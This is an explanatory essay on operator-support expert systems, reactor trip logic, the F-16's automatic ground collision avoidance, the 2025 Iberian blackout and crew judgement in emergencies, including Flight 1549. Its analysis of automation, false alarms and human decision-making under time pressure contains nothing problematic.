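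Halden was also developing a system of this type, called COPMA. It put the written procedures on a screen, helped the operator find the right one and monitored the plant's response. Programs like these might reduce the number of steps that operators skip, which Beare and colleagues had put at 5.4 percent of the actions their procedures required. A test would have to measure both errors and delays, because a screen that makes an operator confirm every step could reduce errors but increase delays. Uhrig's figures for Kuosheng cover the computer's speed but not the crew's.

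The Savannah River program was the best evidence that alarm advice could last in daily use. Pollack described it in 1982, and in 1989 Uhrig wrote that its operators had used it successfully for several years. A more urgent diagnosis automatically replaced a less urgent one on the screen. The system was also part of operator training and tied to the emergency procedures. The aids tested in experiments had none of this background. But "successfully" is a judgement, and Uhrig gave no comparison with crews who worked without the program.

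At the Forsmark 2 reactor in Sweden, a system advised the shift supervisor after an automatic shutdown. This avoids most of the problem with deadlines, because the equipment has already inserted the control rods and the supervisor, who has to keep an overview, is more likely than the operator at the controls to have a minute to read the advice.

The NRC's own program, the Reactor Safety Assessment System, was even further from the controls. The Idaho laboratory was developing it for the agency's operations centre in Bethesda, Maryland, where officials would gather during a serious accident at any American plant. The plan was to treat the person running it as just one participant in the discussion, to discourage people from relying on it too much.

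### Why so few reached the control room

Uhrig explained that programs dealing with operators or control-room procedures were more complicated than the others and might interact with the plant's safety systems. American utilities seemed reluctant to accept this until there was an agreed way to approve such software. He thought the decisive question was whether a failure of the new system could force the existing safety systems to act.

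Expert systems were also hard to test, because one that works with uncertain or incomplete data can have too many possible states for anyone to try them all. IAEA's *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990), from a 1988 specialists' meeting in Vienna, criticized an "often observed casual approach to system development". The specialists saw no prospect of expert systems replacing or outranking people, and nearly all the applications they reviewed gave advice to a human user. They listed real-time diagnosis, accident response and operating procedures among the areas that still posed significant challenges. Nelson and others had originally proposed expert systems for these jobs.

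Uhrig also worried that users might distrust the program and ignore it, or come to depend on it and overlook conflicting instrument readings. Ignoring the program would make it a waste of money, and overlooking the readings could be dangerous. An experiment lasting a day or two with an unfamiliar aid is unlikely to reveal either problem.

He nevertheless thought it essential to keep trying, and saw handling extremely rare accidents as a major potential use. Operators can't train for every unusual combination of failures, and only a few specialists in the country could judge the state of a containment building during a severe accident. A program could bring their knowledge to an isolated plant at any hour. Many such accidents also leave more time for advice. But the experts' knowledge is the weak point, because the rarer the accident, the less experience they have of it and the harder it is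 to test whether their rules are right.

### Testing a program without the operators

Since then, some researchers have tested an adviser's reasoning on recorded or simulated data, without an operator. Hanna, Son and Dinh (2020) did this for the Three Mile Island accident in *Benchmarking an AI-Guided Reasoning-Based Operator Support System on the Three Mile Island*. They wrote rules about the plant in answer set programming, a logic language in which a solver looks for every conclusion consistent with the rules and facts. They then gave the system data for the first 142 minutes of the accident in 8,521 one-second steps.

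The program received 16 quantities, including the coolant pressure and temperature, the pump flows and the water levels in the steam generators. It also received a list of attempted actions, which is how it avoided the crew's mistake about the panel light. When the list showed an order to close the relief valve, the program treated the order as one that might have failed and checked it against the plant's behaviour. Under one rule, the program concluded that the valve was stuck open if it had opened and the pressure had kept falling below the point at which the valve should have closed. Another rule used a high temperature in the drain tank together with low pressure.

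From second 16 onwards, the program inferred that the valve was stuck open. Its rules for that situation called for closing the block valve. The crew closed it at second 8,521, nearly two hours and 22 minutes later.

Hanna and colleagues believed their reasoning system was the first tried on this accident, although Underwood had demonstrated his "consultant" on situations from it in 1982. Hanna and colleagues' test is more thorough because it follows the recorded data through the whole sequence. It shows that a fairly small set of rules can find the fault from a few readings, long before the core is in danger.

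This is weaker evidence that the program would have found the fault in 1979. The researchers knew which valve had stuck, and they chose the 16 quantities because they were relevant to this accident. A program written in advance would need rules for thousands of other components, and it would also need to avoid false alarms. Pressure also falls after an ordinary reactor trip, because the coolant shrinks as it cools, so a rule with its threshold set slightly too high would report a stuck valve after many harmless shutdowns. Running the program on a few hundred of these shutdowns would show how often that happened.

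A crew's response would depend heavily on that number. If the program had wrongly reported a stuck valve after each of the last ten trips, the crew would have had as much reason to ignore the eleventh report as they had to ignore the hot drain pipe.

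## What acts when there is no time for advice?

A crew can ignore a program that reports a stuck valve, but a reactor can shut down automatically whether or not the crew believes there is a fault. Other automatic equipment pulls fighter aircraft out of dives and disconnects power stations from a failing grid. Such equipment avoids the delay of waiting for people to act on advice, but it also has drawbacks.

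### How a reactor trips

The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* follows the signal through a common type of American reactor. If the pressure in the pressurizer climbs too high, the system works like this:

1. Four sensors measure the pressure, each with its own wiring and power supply.
2. An electronic switch on each sensor's circuit compares the reading with a fixed limit, 2,385 psi in the manual's example.
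3. Two separate sets of logic circuits count the switches that have tripped. Two of the four are enough.
4. Each set then cuts the current to a coil that keeps a circuit breaker closed. Power for the mechanisms that hold up the control rods passes through both breakers, so if either one opens, all the rods fall into the core.

The sensor circuits and breakers signal danger by switching off, so a loss of power, their most likely fault, has the same effect as a reading above the limit.

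The eight seconds before the trip at Three Mile Island were mainly the time the pressure took to reach its limit. A plant's safety analysis assumes a cautious response time for each channel (a sensor and its circuit). Engineers can measure the actual times only while the reactor is shut down, and start-up tests at several plants gave shorter times than the analyses assumed. These channels work in real time in the strict sense, because somebody has set a deadline and checked the equipment against it.

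### Why two sensors have to agree

A false trip is expensive and leaves the crew with decay heat to remove, but a missed trip can destroy the core. A 1,000-megawatt plant that stands idle for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth $1.2 million at an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour. According to the NRC's manual, the calculated risk of core damage at the Surry plant in Virginia would be 1,300 times higher if the protection system never worked.

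Voting among the channels reduces both kinds of error. Suppose that each channel has a 1 percent chance of signalling danger when there is none and a 1 percent chance of missing a real danger, and that the channels fail independently:

| Channels needed for a trip | False trip | Missed trip |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of four | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 million |
| Any two of four | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 250,000 |
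| All four | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 25 |

The two-of-four rule is far better than a single channel on both counts. It also lets technicians test a channel while the reactor is running. They set that channel to "trip", and any one of the other three can then shut the reactor down. During the test, the chance of a false trip in this example rises from 1 in 1,700 to about 1 in 34. This increase is a good reason to test only one channel at a time.

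The calculation depends on the channels failing independently. If a technician miscalibrates all four in the same way, they will all miss the same danger. Even if this happened only one time in 10,000, it would be 25 times as likely as a miss from independent faults.

Designers respond to this problem with diversity, using different measurements and mechanisms for the same job. At one plant described by the NRC, emergency equipment starts on low pressure in the pressurizer, low pressure in a steam line, low coolant temperature or high pressure in the containment building. Each measurement has its own two-of-four vote, and an operator can also start the equipment by hand. Similarly, each of the breakers has one coil that opens it by losing power and another that opens it by receiving power, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*.

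### Logic that engineers can test completely

Four switches, each either tripped or not, have 16 possible combinations, 11 of which call for a trip. The NRC's manual describes a tester that checks every combination while the plant is running, using electrical pulses too short to trip the breakers.

An expert system is much harder to test exhaustively. Fifty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a quadrillion ways, and a computer that checked a million combinations a second would need more than 35 years to check them all. The trip logic also has no variable-length chain of rules, so its response time doesn't grow as more things go wrong.

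Designers keep the hardware simple for similar reasons. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two proposed reactors in Texas, calls for proven technology so that engineers have enough records of past failures to judge its reliability. In *Development, Application and Licensing of FPGA Based Safety Systems*, Tuite and Carvajal argue for chips whose circuits engineers configure for one job, because they make for a simpler design than a general-purpose processor. Both authors work for Westinghouse, which sells such a system.

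Because the trip system is this simple, it can't diagnose anything. It responds to high pressure whatever the cause, so it also works in some accidents that nobody foresaw, as long as they push a measured quantity past its limit. But it can only start the responses that its designers connected to it. At Three Mile Island it inserted the control rods on time, but it couldn't close the block valve.

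### Cooling that gives people more time

Decay heat lasts for days, so faster protection doesn't help with it. Passive cooling gives people longer to respond. It uses gravity, evaporation and the natural rise of warm water instead of pumps, so it needs no outside electricity once it has started. Westinghouse's AP1000 is a well-known reactor that uses it.

In an invented example, a reactor's decay heat averages 20 megawatts over three days, and a tank above the core absorbs the heat as its water warms up and boils away. Each kilogram of cold water takes up about 2.6 megajoules, so the tank loses 7.7 kilograms a second, or about 28 tonnes an hour. A tank holding 2,000 tonnes would last 72 hours, giving the crew three days to find out what is wrong and arrange for more water.

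Passive systems usually need a few valves to open, and a crew that has misdiagnosed the problem could close them again, as the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the injection of emergency cooling water. Extra time helps only if the crew uses it to find and correct the mistake.

### How an F-16 avoids the ground

A pilot may have only a few seconds to avoid a crash. In controlled flight into terrain, a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't avoid it in time. The pilot may be disoriented, or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of deaths in the F-16 fighter to such crashes.

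*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains why the warnings the Air Force first tried were not enough. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, a disoriented pilot may respond wrongly, and false alarms lead other pilots to distrust the warnings. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) therefore briefly takes control of the aircraft.

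*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes how an automatic system can keep an aircraft from hitting the ground. The computer takes the aircraft's position and motion from existing instruments and the height of the ground from a stored digital map. It reduces the terrain ahead to a profile of the highest point at each distance. It also predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. After a short delay, the aircraft would roll until its wings were level, pull up at five times the force of gravity (5 g) and climb. When this path, with an allowance for errors, is about to touch the terrain profile, the autopilot carries out the recovery.

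Many safe flights head towards the ground for a while, so an alarm that sounded every time would go off constantly. The system therefore acts only when the aircraft is about to lose its escape route.

Earlier systems measured height above the ground, but Auto GCAS measures the time left to recover. In an invented example, an aircraft is flying at 200 metres a second, takes one second to roll level and pulls up along a circle with a radius of 900 metres. The system acts half a second before it would be too late to recover.

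| | 60° dive | 10° dive |
|---|---|---|
| Height lost while rolling | 173 m | 35 m |
| Height lost in the pull-up | 450 m | 14 m |
| Height lost in the half-second margin | 87 m | 17 m |
| **Height at which the system acts** | **710 m** | **66 m** |

A fixed limit of 710 metres would save the aircraft in the steep dive but interrupt every low-level flight, and a limit of 66 metres would not save it. The half-second margin works for both the steep dive and low-level flight.

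### Waiting until the pilot could no longer recover

Test pilots helped set the margin by flying towards terrain and pulling up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They also rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds, so the engineers set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. A pilot who still hasn't pulled up by then has almost certainly lost track of the danger, and it is too late to recover unaided.

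This leaves the computer very little room for error, but the designers thought interfering with the pilot was worse. Skoog listed their criteria in order of priority: do no harm, avoid impeding the pilot, and prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

Auto GCAS needs to avoid needless pull-ups because pilots can switch it off. Suppose a pilot needs rescuing once in 100,000 flight hours and the system pulls up needlessly once in 1,000 hours. There would be 100 needless pull-ups for every rescue, and pilots who switched the system off in response would lose its protection. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the system's ability to avoid false alarms was the main reason they trusted it.

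The pilots also liked the manoeuvre because it was the one they had been trained to fly. Two arrows on the display in front of the pilot move towards each other as the system gets closer to acting, so a conscious pilot can see when it is about to take over. When the danger has passed, the autopilot returns control to the pilot. Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* says that in most cases the computer needs control for a second or less. A conscious pilot can pull harder than the autopilot to recover sooner.

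### Aircraft saved and unwanted recoveries

The AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the difference may be one more rescue. In one case described by Air Combat Command, a student pilot had passed out, and his instructor could see the dive but could not stop it. The aircraft was less than four seconds from the ground when it rolled upright and climbed.

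In two rescues, the system acted at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. Both pilots regained consciousness by themselves during the pull-up and helped, but the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that their own actions would have come too late.

The AFRL also says the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes in the F-16. That figure is an estimate of the share of past accidents the design would have prevented, not its success rate in service.

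The evidence on unwanted activations comes mainly from tests. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base reported more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in about 141 flight hours, and an engineer aboard the last flight saw no unwanted activations even as the aircraft kicked up dust from the desert floor. Pilots deliberately provoked the system on most of those flights, so the results can't show how often it activates unnecessarily on ordinary missions. The public tallies of saves can't either. Edwards Air Force Base says engineers have adjusted the path prediction and height allowances since 2010 to protect pilots in more situations with fewer unwanted activations.

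Other designers still find it difficult to avoid nuisances. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) wrote in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* that research on such systems had paid too little attention to this problem.

Auto GCAS also depends on what its designers put into it. It compares the escape path with a stored map, so it can't avoid a new tower that isn't on the map. It checks its own data because a faulty position or height reading could make it fly a healthy aircraft into danger. If the data fail these checks, doing nothing is safer, even though it leaves the pilot unprotected. Pilots may also take more risks because they expect the system to save them.

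### Half an hour to respond, then about 80 seconds

The F-16's computer controls one aircraft and can pull it up without accounting for the effect on the rest of the fleet. Equipment on an electricity grid has to account for effects elsewhere on the grid, because every power station affects the voltage around it.

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and published its final report in March 2026. The panel called the blackout the first of its kind because rising voltage had spread the failure.

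Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Nearby voltage rises when equipment supplies reactive power and falls when equipment absorbs it. Long lines that carry little power supply more reactive power than they absorb, so reducing the flow through a line tends to raise its voltage.

| Clock time (p.m.) | Event |
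|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power swings back and forth on the Iberian grid, about 0.6 times a second |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | A slower swing runs across the European grid, 0.2 times a second |
| 12:32:00 | The swings have stopped; voltage begins to rise, and large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
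| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

For the first 29 minutes, Spanish and French operators were in charge. They followed an agreed plan for damping the swings, which included reducing exports and reconnecting lines within Spain. The plan worked, but it left some lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing for journalists, the operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had been low during the swings.

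When the voltage began to climb, the operators had about 58 percent of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity in use. They switched these coils by hand and had no time to connect the rest. The grid fell out of step 79 seconds after the voltage began to rise and 22 seconds after the transformer near Granada disconnected. The crew in the earlier example would have needed more than 22 seconds just to read the advice.

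According to a section of the final report reproduced in the blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026), Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent too high for 16 seconds. The European scale for grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, so this episode was too short to count.

Advice could have been useful before 12:32. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) reports that operators had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. They would have had minutes to act on such a display, or on a program's recommendation to connect more coils while the voltage was still acceptable. EPRI, the American utilities' research institute, noted that voltages at several places had risen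 into the emergency range during the morning. Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, said that earlier action on voltage could have avoided the point of no return, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

### How plants that protected themselves brought down the grid

High voltage can damage a power station's equipment, so protective devices disconnect the station when the voltage crosses a limit. But many of the Spanish plants had been absorbing reactive power, which held the voltage down, so, as Modern Power Systems explains, each disconnection pushed the voltage higher for the remaining plants.

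Suppose five plants disconnect at 436, 438, 440, 442 and 444 kilovolts (kV), and each disconnection raises the grid voltage by 3 kV. The grid is at 435 kV when a disturbance adds 1 kV. The first plant disconnects, which raises the voltage to 439 kV and disconnects the second. The voltage is then 442 kV, so the third and fourth plants disconnect. That raises it to 448 kV, and the fifth disconnects too. The 1 kV disturbance has disconnected every plant and raised the voltage by 16 kV, to 451 kV. If all five limits had been 5 kV higher, none of the plants would have disconnected.

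The real margin was just as thin. Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* points out that Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kV, while generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. The panel also found that many protective devices had settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs, and that some plants disconnected before the voltage reached the required level. It couldn't explain every disconnection because several owners had no fault records.

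Plants that stayed connected could make matters worse, because many wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 when its output drops to 50 MW, even if the voltage is already too high. Small rooftop solar systems also switched off, so their owners drew electricity from the grid. This changed the flows again and reduced the load on some high-voltage lines.

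The last automatic defence was load shedding, which is meant for a shortage of generation. A shortage makes the grid's frequency drop, and equipment then disconnects some customers to restore the balance. Load shedding started at 12:33:19, as designed. But customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, and a slide presentation by EPRG (2026), an energy research group at Cambridge, lists the accidental loss of this absorption among the steps that pushed the voltage up further. The panel concluded that load shedding couldn't stop the blackout because the problem was overvoltage. A direct-current cable to France stayed at its fixed power setting while the grid failed.

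### What the designers propose, and who disagrees

The panel mostly recommends better automatic control. Wind and solar plants should adjust their reactive power to the voltage, generators should stay connected through higher voltages, and load shedding should account for rapid voltage changes. The panel also wants the normal voltage range across Europe to end at 420 kV, which would leave a wider gap below the level at which plants disconnect. All of these changes can be made with existing technology.

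Each remedy has a drawback. A plant that stays connected longer helps everyone else but risks damaging its own equipment, so its owner has little reason to volunteer. Coils that switch automatically could respond to a brief swing, as operators did by hand that day, and leave the grid less prepared for what follows. Engineers would have to test these coils against the whole grid, which has too many states to check one by one, unlike the 16 combinations of a reactor's trip logic.

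A lack of inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in speed, is a popular but weak explanation for the blackout. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid.

The companies still disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that its coils had worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that some generators had failed to provide. Marina Serrano, head of the utilities' association, blamed the operator for scheduling the year's lowest level of conventional spinning generation that day despite repeated warnings about voltage, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). The panel's findings support parts of both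 arguments. Some conventional generators did not meet their reactive power requirements, but the rules didn't specify how quickly they had to respond, and they faced no penalty for falling short.

After the collapse, restoring supply was again work for people, and it took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* that in October 2026 the regulator criticised the grid operator for poor coordination during that work. The regulator wants the operator to monitor the power stations that restart the grid more closely, and it warned that nobody has ever fully tested the restoration process.

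## What can people do that the written rules did not foresee?

People follow a written plan to restore a grid after a blackout. A reactor crew also works mostly from written instructions after the automatic protection has acted. Once a reactor trips, the crew has to follow emergency operating procedures, which set out step by step what to check and which controls to operate. These procedures do not cover every accident, so the crew sometimes has to do more than read them correctly.

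In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) examined whether following the written procedures correctly is enough in an emergency. They designed four emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover and ran them on the training simulators of two nuclear plants during the crews' regular refresher training. Up to 11 crews took part at each plant, which gave 38 usable cases. They filmed the crews, then searched the tapes for anything an operator did or said that the procedures had not called for.

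They were looking for two activities, situation assessment and response planning. Situation assessment means finding an explanation for everything observed. It is broader than diagnosis because it includes harmless causes, such as the crew lowering the pressure by cooling the plant. Response planning means deciding what to do, including judging whether the current procedure is leading to the right outcome.

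### A leak outside containment

Two of the emergencies began with a leak from the reactor's high-pressure coolant system into the residual heat removal system, whose pipes are built for low pressure and run outside the containment building. The researchers timed the symptoms to make the leak hard to recognise:

1. Coolant leaks into the low-pressure pipes.
2. A relief valve on those pipes opens and sends the coolant to a drain tank inside containment.
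3. The tank bursts, and radiation alarms sound inside containment.
4. Something in the low-pressure system breaks. In one version it is a pipe outside containment, and in the other a heat exchanger connected to a separate cooling system.

By the third stage, the plant looked as if it had an ordinary broken pipe inside containment, and the procedures led the crew to the instructions for that accident.

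In the first version, one step in those instructions was to find and isolate the leak, with no explanation of how. Eight of the 11 crews worked out that a single leak into the low-pressure system explained the symptoms both inside and outside containment. Two crews concluded that there were two separate leaks. The last crew concluded only that something was wrong with the low-pressure system.

One of the successful crews, Crew J, had missed an early alarm for high pressure in the low-pressure pipes. They started from the drain tank, which had overheated at the beginning, and used the plant's drawings to list everything that empties into it. They suspected the seals of the main coolant pumps. To test this, they closed off the flow from the seals, but the leak continued. Then they went through the printed record of alarms, found the one they had missed, and worked out how coolant could be flowing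 backwards through the low-pressure system. Before proposing to close a valve there, they checked that the plant did not need the pump behind it at that moment.

A rule-based program can't do any of this once none of its rules match. But Crew J took about 41 minutes from the reactor trip to find the source of the leak, including 13 minutes after they reached the step about finding it. The operators of the Iberian grid had little more than a minute. Another crew with much the same clues as Crew J never found the source.

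Having several people in the room helped. Three crews began with an unlikely explanation and later replaced it with a better one, each time proposed by a different person from the first.

In the second version, the procedures did include instructions for this kind of leak, but eight of the nine crews could not get to them by following the steps. Six of these crews reached the step that checks for radiation outside containment before there was any, and they had no reason under the rules to come back to it. The other two never reached that step.

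Five of the nine crews realised early on that the leak was unusual, because the humidity and pressure inside containment should have been rising faster with so much coolant disappearing.

### Procedures that led in a circle

One crew in the second version found itself going round a loop:

1. The instructions for a coolant leak asked whether the pressure was stable or rising. It was rising slightly, so the crew had to switch to the instructions for ending emergency injection.
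2. Those instructions had the crew stop all but one of the charging pumps, which push water into the coolant system. The pressure then fell.
3. Because the pressure was falling, the crew had to return to the start of the leak instructions and turn the pumps back on.
4. The pressure rose slightly again, and the crew switched to the instructions for ending injection a second time.

The pumps could just keep up with the leak, so the crew could have repeated this loop in the procedures indefinitely, but they needed to start cooling the plant and lowering its pressure. The shift technical adviser, who gives the crew engineering advice, noticed the loop on the second round. He suggested leaving the pump off so that the pressure would be falling when they next reached the deciding question, and the procedures would then direct them to the cooldown. The others studied the procedures with him and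 agreed.

Holding back water during a leak was also the mistake at Three Mile Island. But here the adviser had first noted that the coolant was well below its boiling point. Still, an expert on the procedures later told the researchers he would have preferred that the crew turn the pumps back on and refuse to leave the leak instructions a second time.

Another crew noticed that a badly worded step would have sent them to the procedure for a broken steam generator tube because there was no sign of a broken tube. The operator reading the procedure told his supervisor he was going to deviate from it, and the supervisor approved.

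### Another relief valve that only looked closed

The other two emergencies began with the loss of all feedwater. While the crew tries to restore the feedwater, the procedure requires them to briefly open the pressurizer's relief valve and then close it. In the simulation, the valve kept leaking although its indicator showed it as closed.

The leak lowered the pressure and water level in the coolant system, but it was easy to overlook because the crew's attempts to restore feedwater caused cooling that had the same effect. The procedures didn't help crews find the leak, but most recognised that their own actions couldn't explain everything they saw. In one version, two crews blamed the cooling for the whole change and decided against starting emergency injection.

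The crews did worst when the written procedures left a decision to them. They had blocked the automatic start of emergency injection, as an earlier step required. After that, the only guidance was a caution that they might have to start it by hand if conditions got worse. In the version where feedwater never came back, conditions did get worse, until steam collected in the reactor vessel. Starting injection would have counteracted the leak but could have delayed the return of feedwater. Roth and colleagues found that most crews did not realise they were free to decide whether to start injection, and few showed any sign of weighing the two dangers. Most let the plant deteriorate until it met a criterion for which the procedures gave explicit instructions.

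In the version where the crews did restore feedwater, the procedures sent them back to their earlier instructions, and some of those steps would have cut the feedwater off again. Most crews saw this and skipped those steps. The procedure writers had expected such conflicts and noted in a background document that operators would need to use judgement.

### How much the simulator study can prove

In each scenario, at least one crew, or about 10 percent, struggled to find the source of the problem and deal with it, partly because of poor communication. In the second version of the leak, a shift supervisor saw that the drain tank had burst but did not tell the operator directing the response. That crew found the trouble in the low-pressure system only late and by accident.

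The 10 percent figure is rough. If 4 of 38 cases count as failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 24 percent. The figure also applies only to emergencies that the researchers made difficult on purpose, and to crews who knew they were taking part in a study of challenging emergencies. A crew on an ordinary shift might be slower to suspect something unusual.

The study had no comparison group of crews who followed the written rules exactly, so it can't show how much judgement improved the outcome overall. The benefit is clear enough in particular cases, because following the rules would have kept one crew in a loop and led others to shut off their own feedwater.

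Writing better procedures has fixed some of these faults. The plants' owners corrected the badly worded step, and by 1994 the industry's guidelines gave crews a direct route from the ordinary leak instructions to those for a leak outside containment. But somebody had to run into each gap before anyone could close it, and Roth and colleagues expected the same types of gap to turn up in other emergencies.

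### Deciding without comparing options

Crew J had time to study drawings. To learn how people manage without that time, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting crews in the 1980s. The commanders usually thought of only one option, fewer than the two that the researchers had expected a commander under pressure to compare.

Klein described the process with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for his work on errors of judgement, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). The commander recognises the fire as similar to others he has seen or imagined, and a plausible action comes to mind. He runs through the action in his head to see whether it would work here. If it would, he goes ahead. If it has a flaw, he tries to fix it, and considers another option only if he can't. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision.

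The method saves time because it stops at the first workable answer. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to think an option through. Comparing five options then takes 100 seconds. If each option that comes to mind has an 80 percent chance of being good enough, a commander who tests them one at a time needs 1.25 attempts on average, or 25 seconds. But he may never think of a better option. Guardian, the patient monitor, also saved time at the risk of missing a better action, because it stopped searching at the first adequate one.

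Relying on a first idea works only if the idea is a good one. Chess masters can rely on theirs because, by one estimate, they recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. Experienced nurses in intensive care for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers questioned them about particular babies, the nurses identified a range of signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A programmer who asked these nurses only for their rules would have missed much of what they knew.

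### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman had spent much of his career collecting examples of bad intuition, and Klein examples of good. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions that must both hold before an intuition deserves trust:

- The situation has to offer reliable cues. A building that is about to collapse probably gives some sign of it. A share price that is about to fall probably does not, because traders would already have acted on the sign.
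- The expert needs enough practice to learn the cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

*Expertise in Decision Making*, a later handbook chapter by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus that skilled judgement exists. Researchers now disagree only about the conditions that produce it.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because an intuition based on skill and one based on a misleading resemblance feel the same to the expert. Misleading feedback can also strengthen a false intuition. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions often came true.

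Skill in one task also doesn't carry over to the next, even within the same profession. A reactor crew that has practised a turbine trip many times meets both conditions for that event, which is consistent with the quick responses that Beare and colleagues measured. An accident that nobody has imagined fails the second condition, because the crew could not have practised for it. The useful skill then is noticing that the case fits no familiar pattern and stopping to think. The five crews who missed the humidity did this, but the operator who cut back injection at Three Mile Island did not, because the rising water level looked familiar.

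Formulas can do better than experts where cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, that compared human judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. Much of the formulas' advantage comes from giving the same answer to the same case every time. But a formula needs many similar past cases, and there are none for an unforeseen accident.

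### Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people aboard, hit a flock of geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. The times below come mainly from the cockpit recording, as given in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

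| Clock time (p.m.) | Since the birds struck | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27:11 | 0 | The birds strike |
| 3:27:19 | 8 s | The captain turns on the engine ignition |
| 3:27:21 | 10 s | He starts the auxiliary power unit |
| 3:27:23 | 12 s | He takes over the controls from the first officer |
| 3:27:28 | 17 s | He asks for the checklist for the loss of both engines |
| 3:27:33 | 22 s | He radios that the aircraft is turning back to LaGuardia |
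| 3:27:50 | 39 s | The first officer reads out the first step |
| 3:28:05 | 54 s | The controller offers a runway at LaGuardia; the captain declines and mentions the Hudson River |
| 3:28:46 | 1 min 35 s | He doubts that he can reach any runway but asks about Teterboro, in New Jersey |
| 3:29:11 | 2 min | He tells the passengers to brace |
| 3:29:21 | 2 min 10 s | The controller offers a runway at Teterboro; the captain declines |
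| 3:29:44 | 2 min 33 s | The first officer reports that the engines have not restarted; the captain calls for the flaps |
| 3:30:43 | 3 min 32 s | The recording ends as the aircraft comes down on the river |

The auxiliary power unit is a small extra engine that generates electricity. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started it 29 seconds before the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, read out anything from the checklist. The investigators thought this helped because it kept the flight computers powered whatever happened to the main engines.

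Skiles worked through the checklist while Sullenberger flew. He reached the first step 22 seconds after the captain asked for the checklist. The third item he read out was the best airspeed for restarting the engines, 300 knots, and both pilots agreed at once that they didn't have it. The aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the strike. The airline's checklist was meant for a failure at cruising height, where a pilot can dive to gain speed and has many minutes to spare. The crew never got beyond the first of its three parts.

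One step called for switching the engines off and waiting 30 seconds before switching them on again. Skiles had the first engine's switch back on about 9 seconds after starting that step, and the second engine's within 16 seconds. He did not say whether he cut the waits short on purpose, but two full waits, one after the other, would have taken more than a quarter of the flight's last three and a half minutes.

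The aircraft's advisory systems were of little help. The collision avoidance system announced traffic, a helicopter below. In the last minute and a half, the ground warning system issued 15 alerts, including "terrain, terrain, pull up", but the crew had no power to climb.

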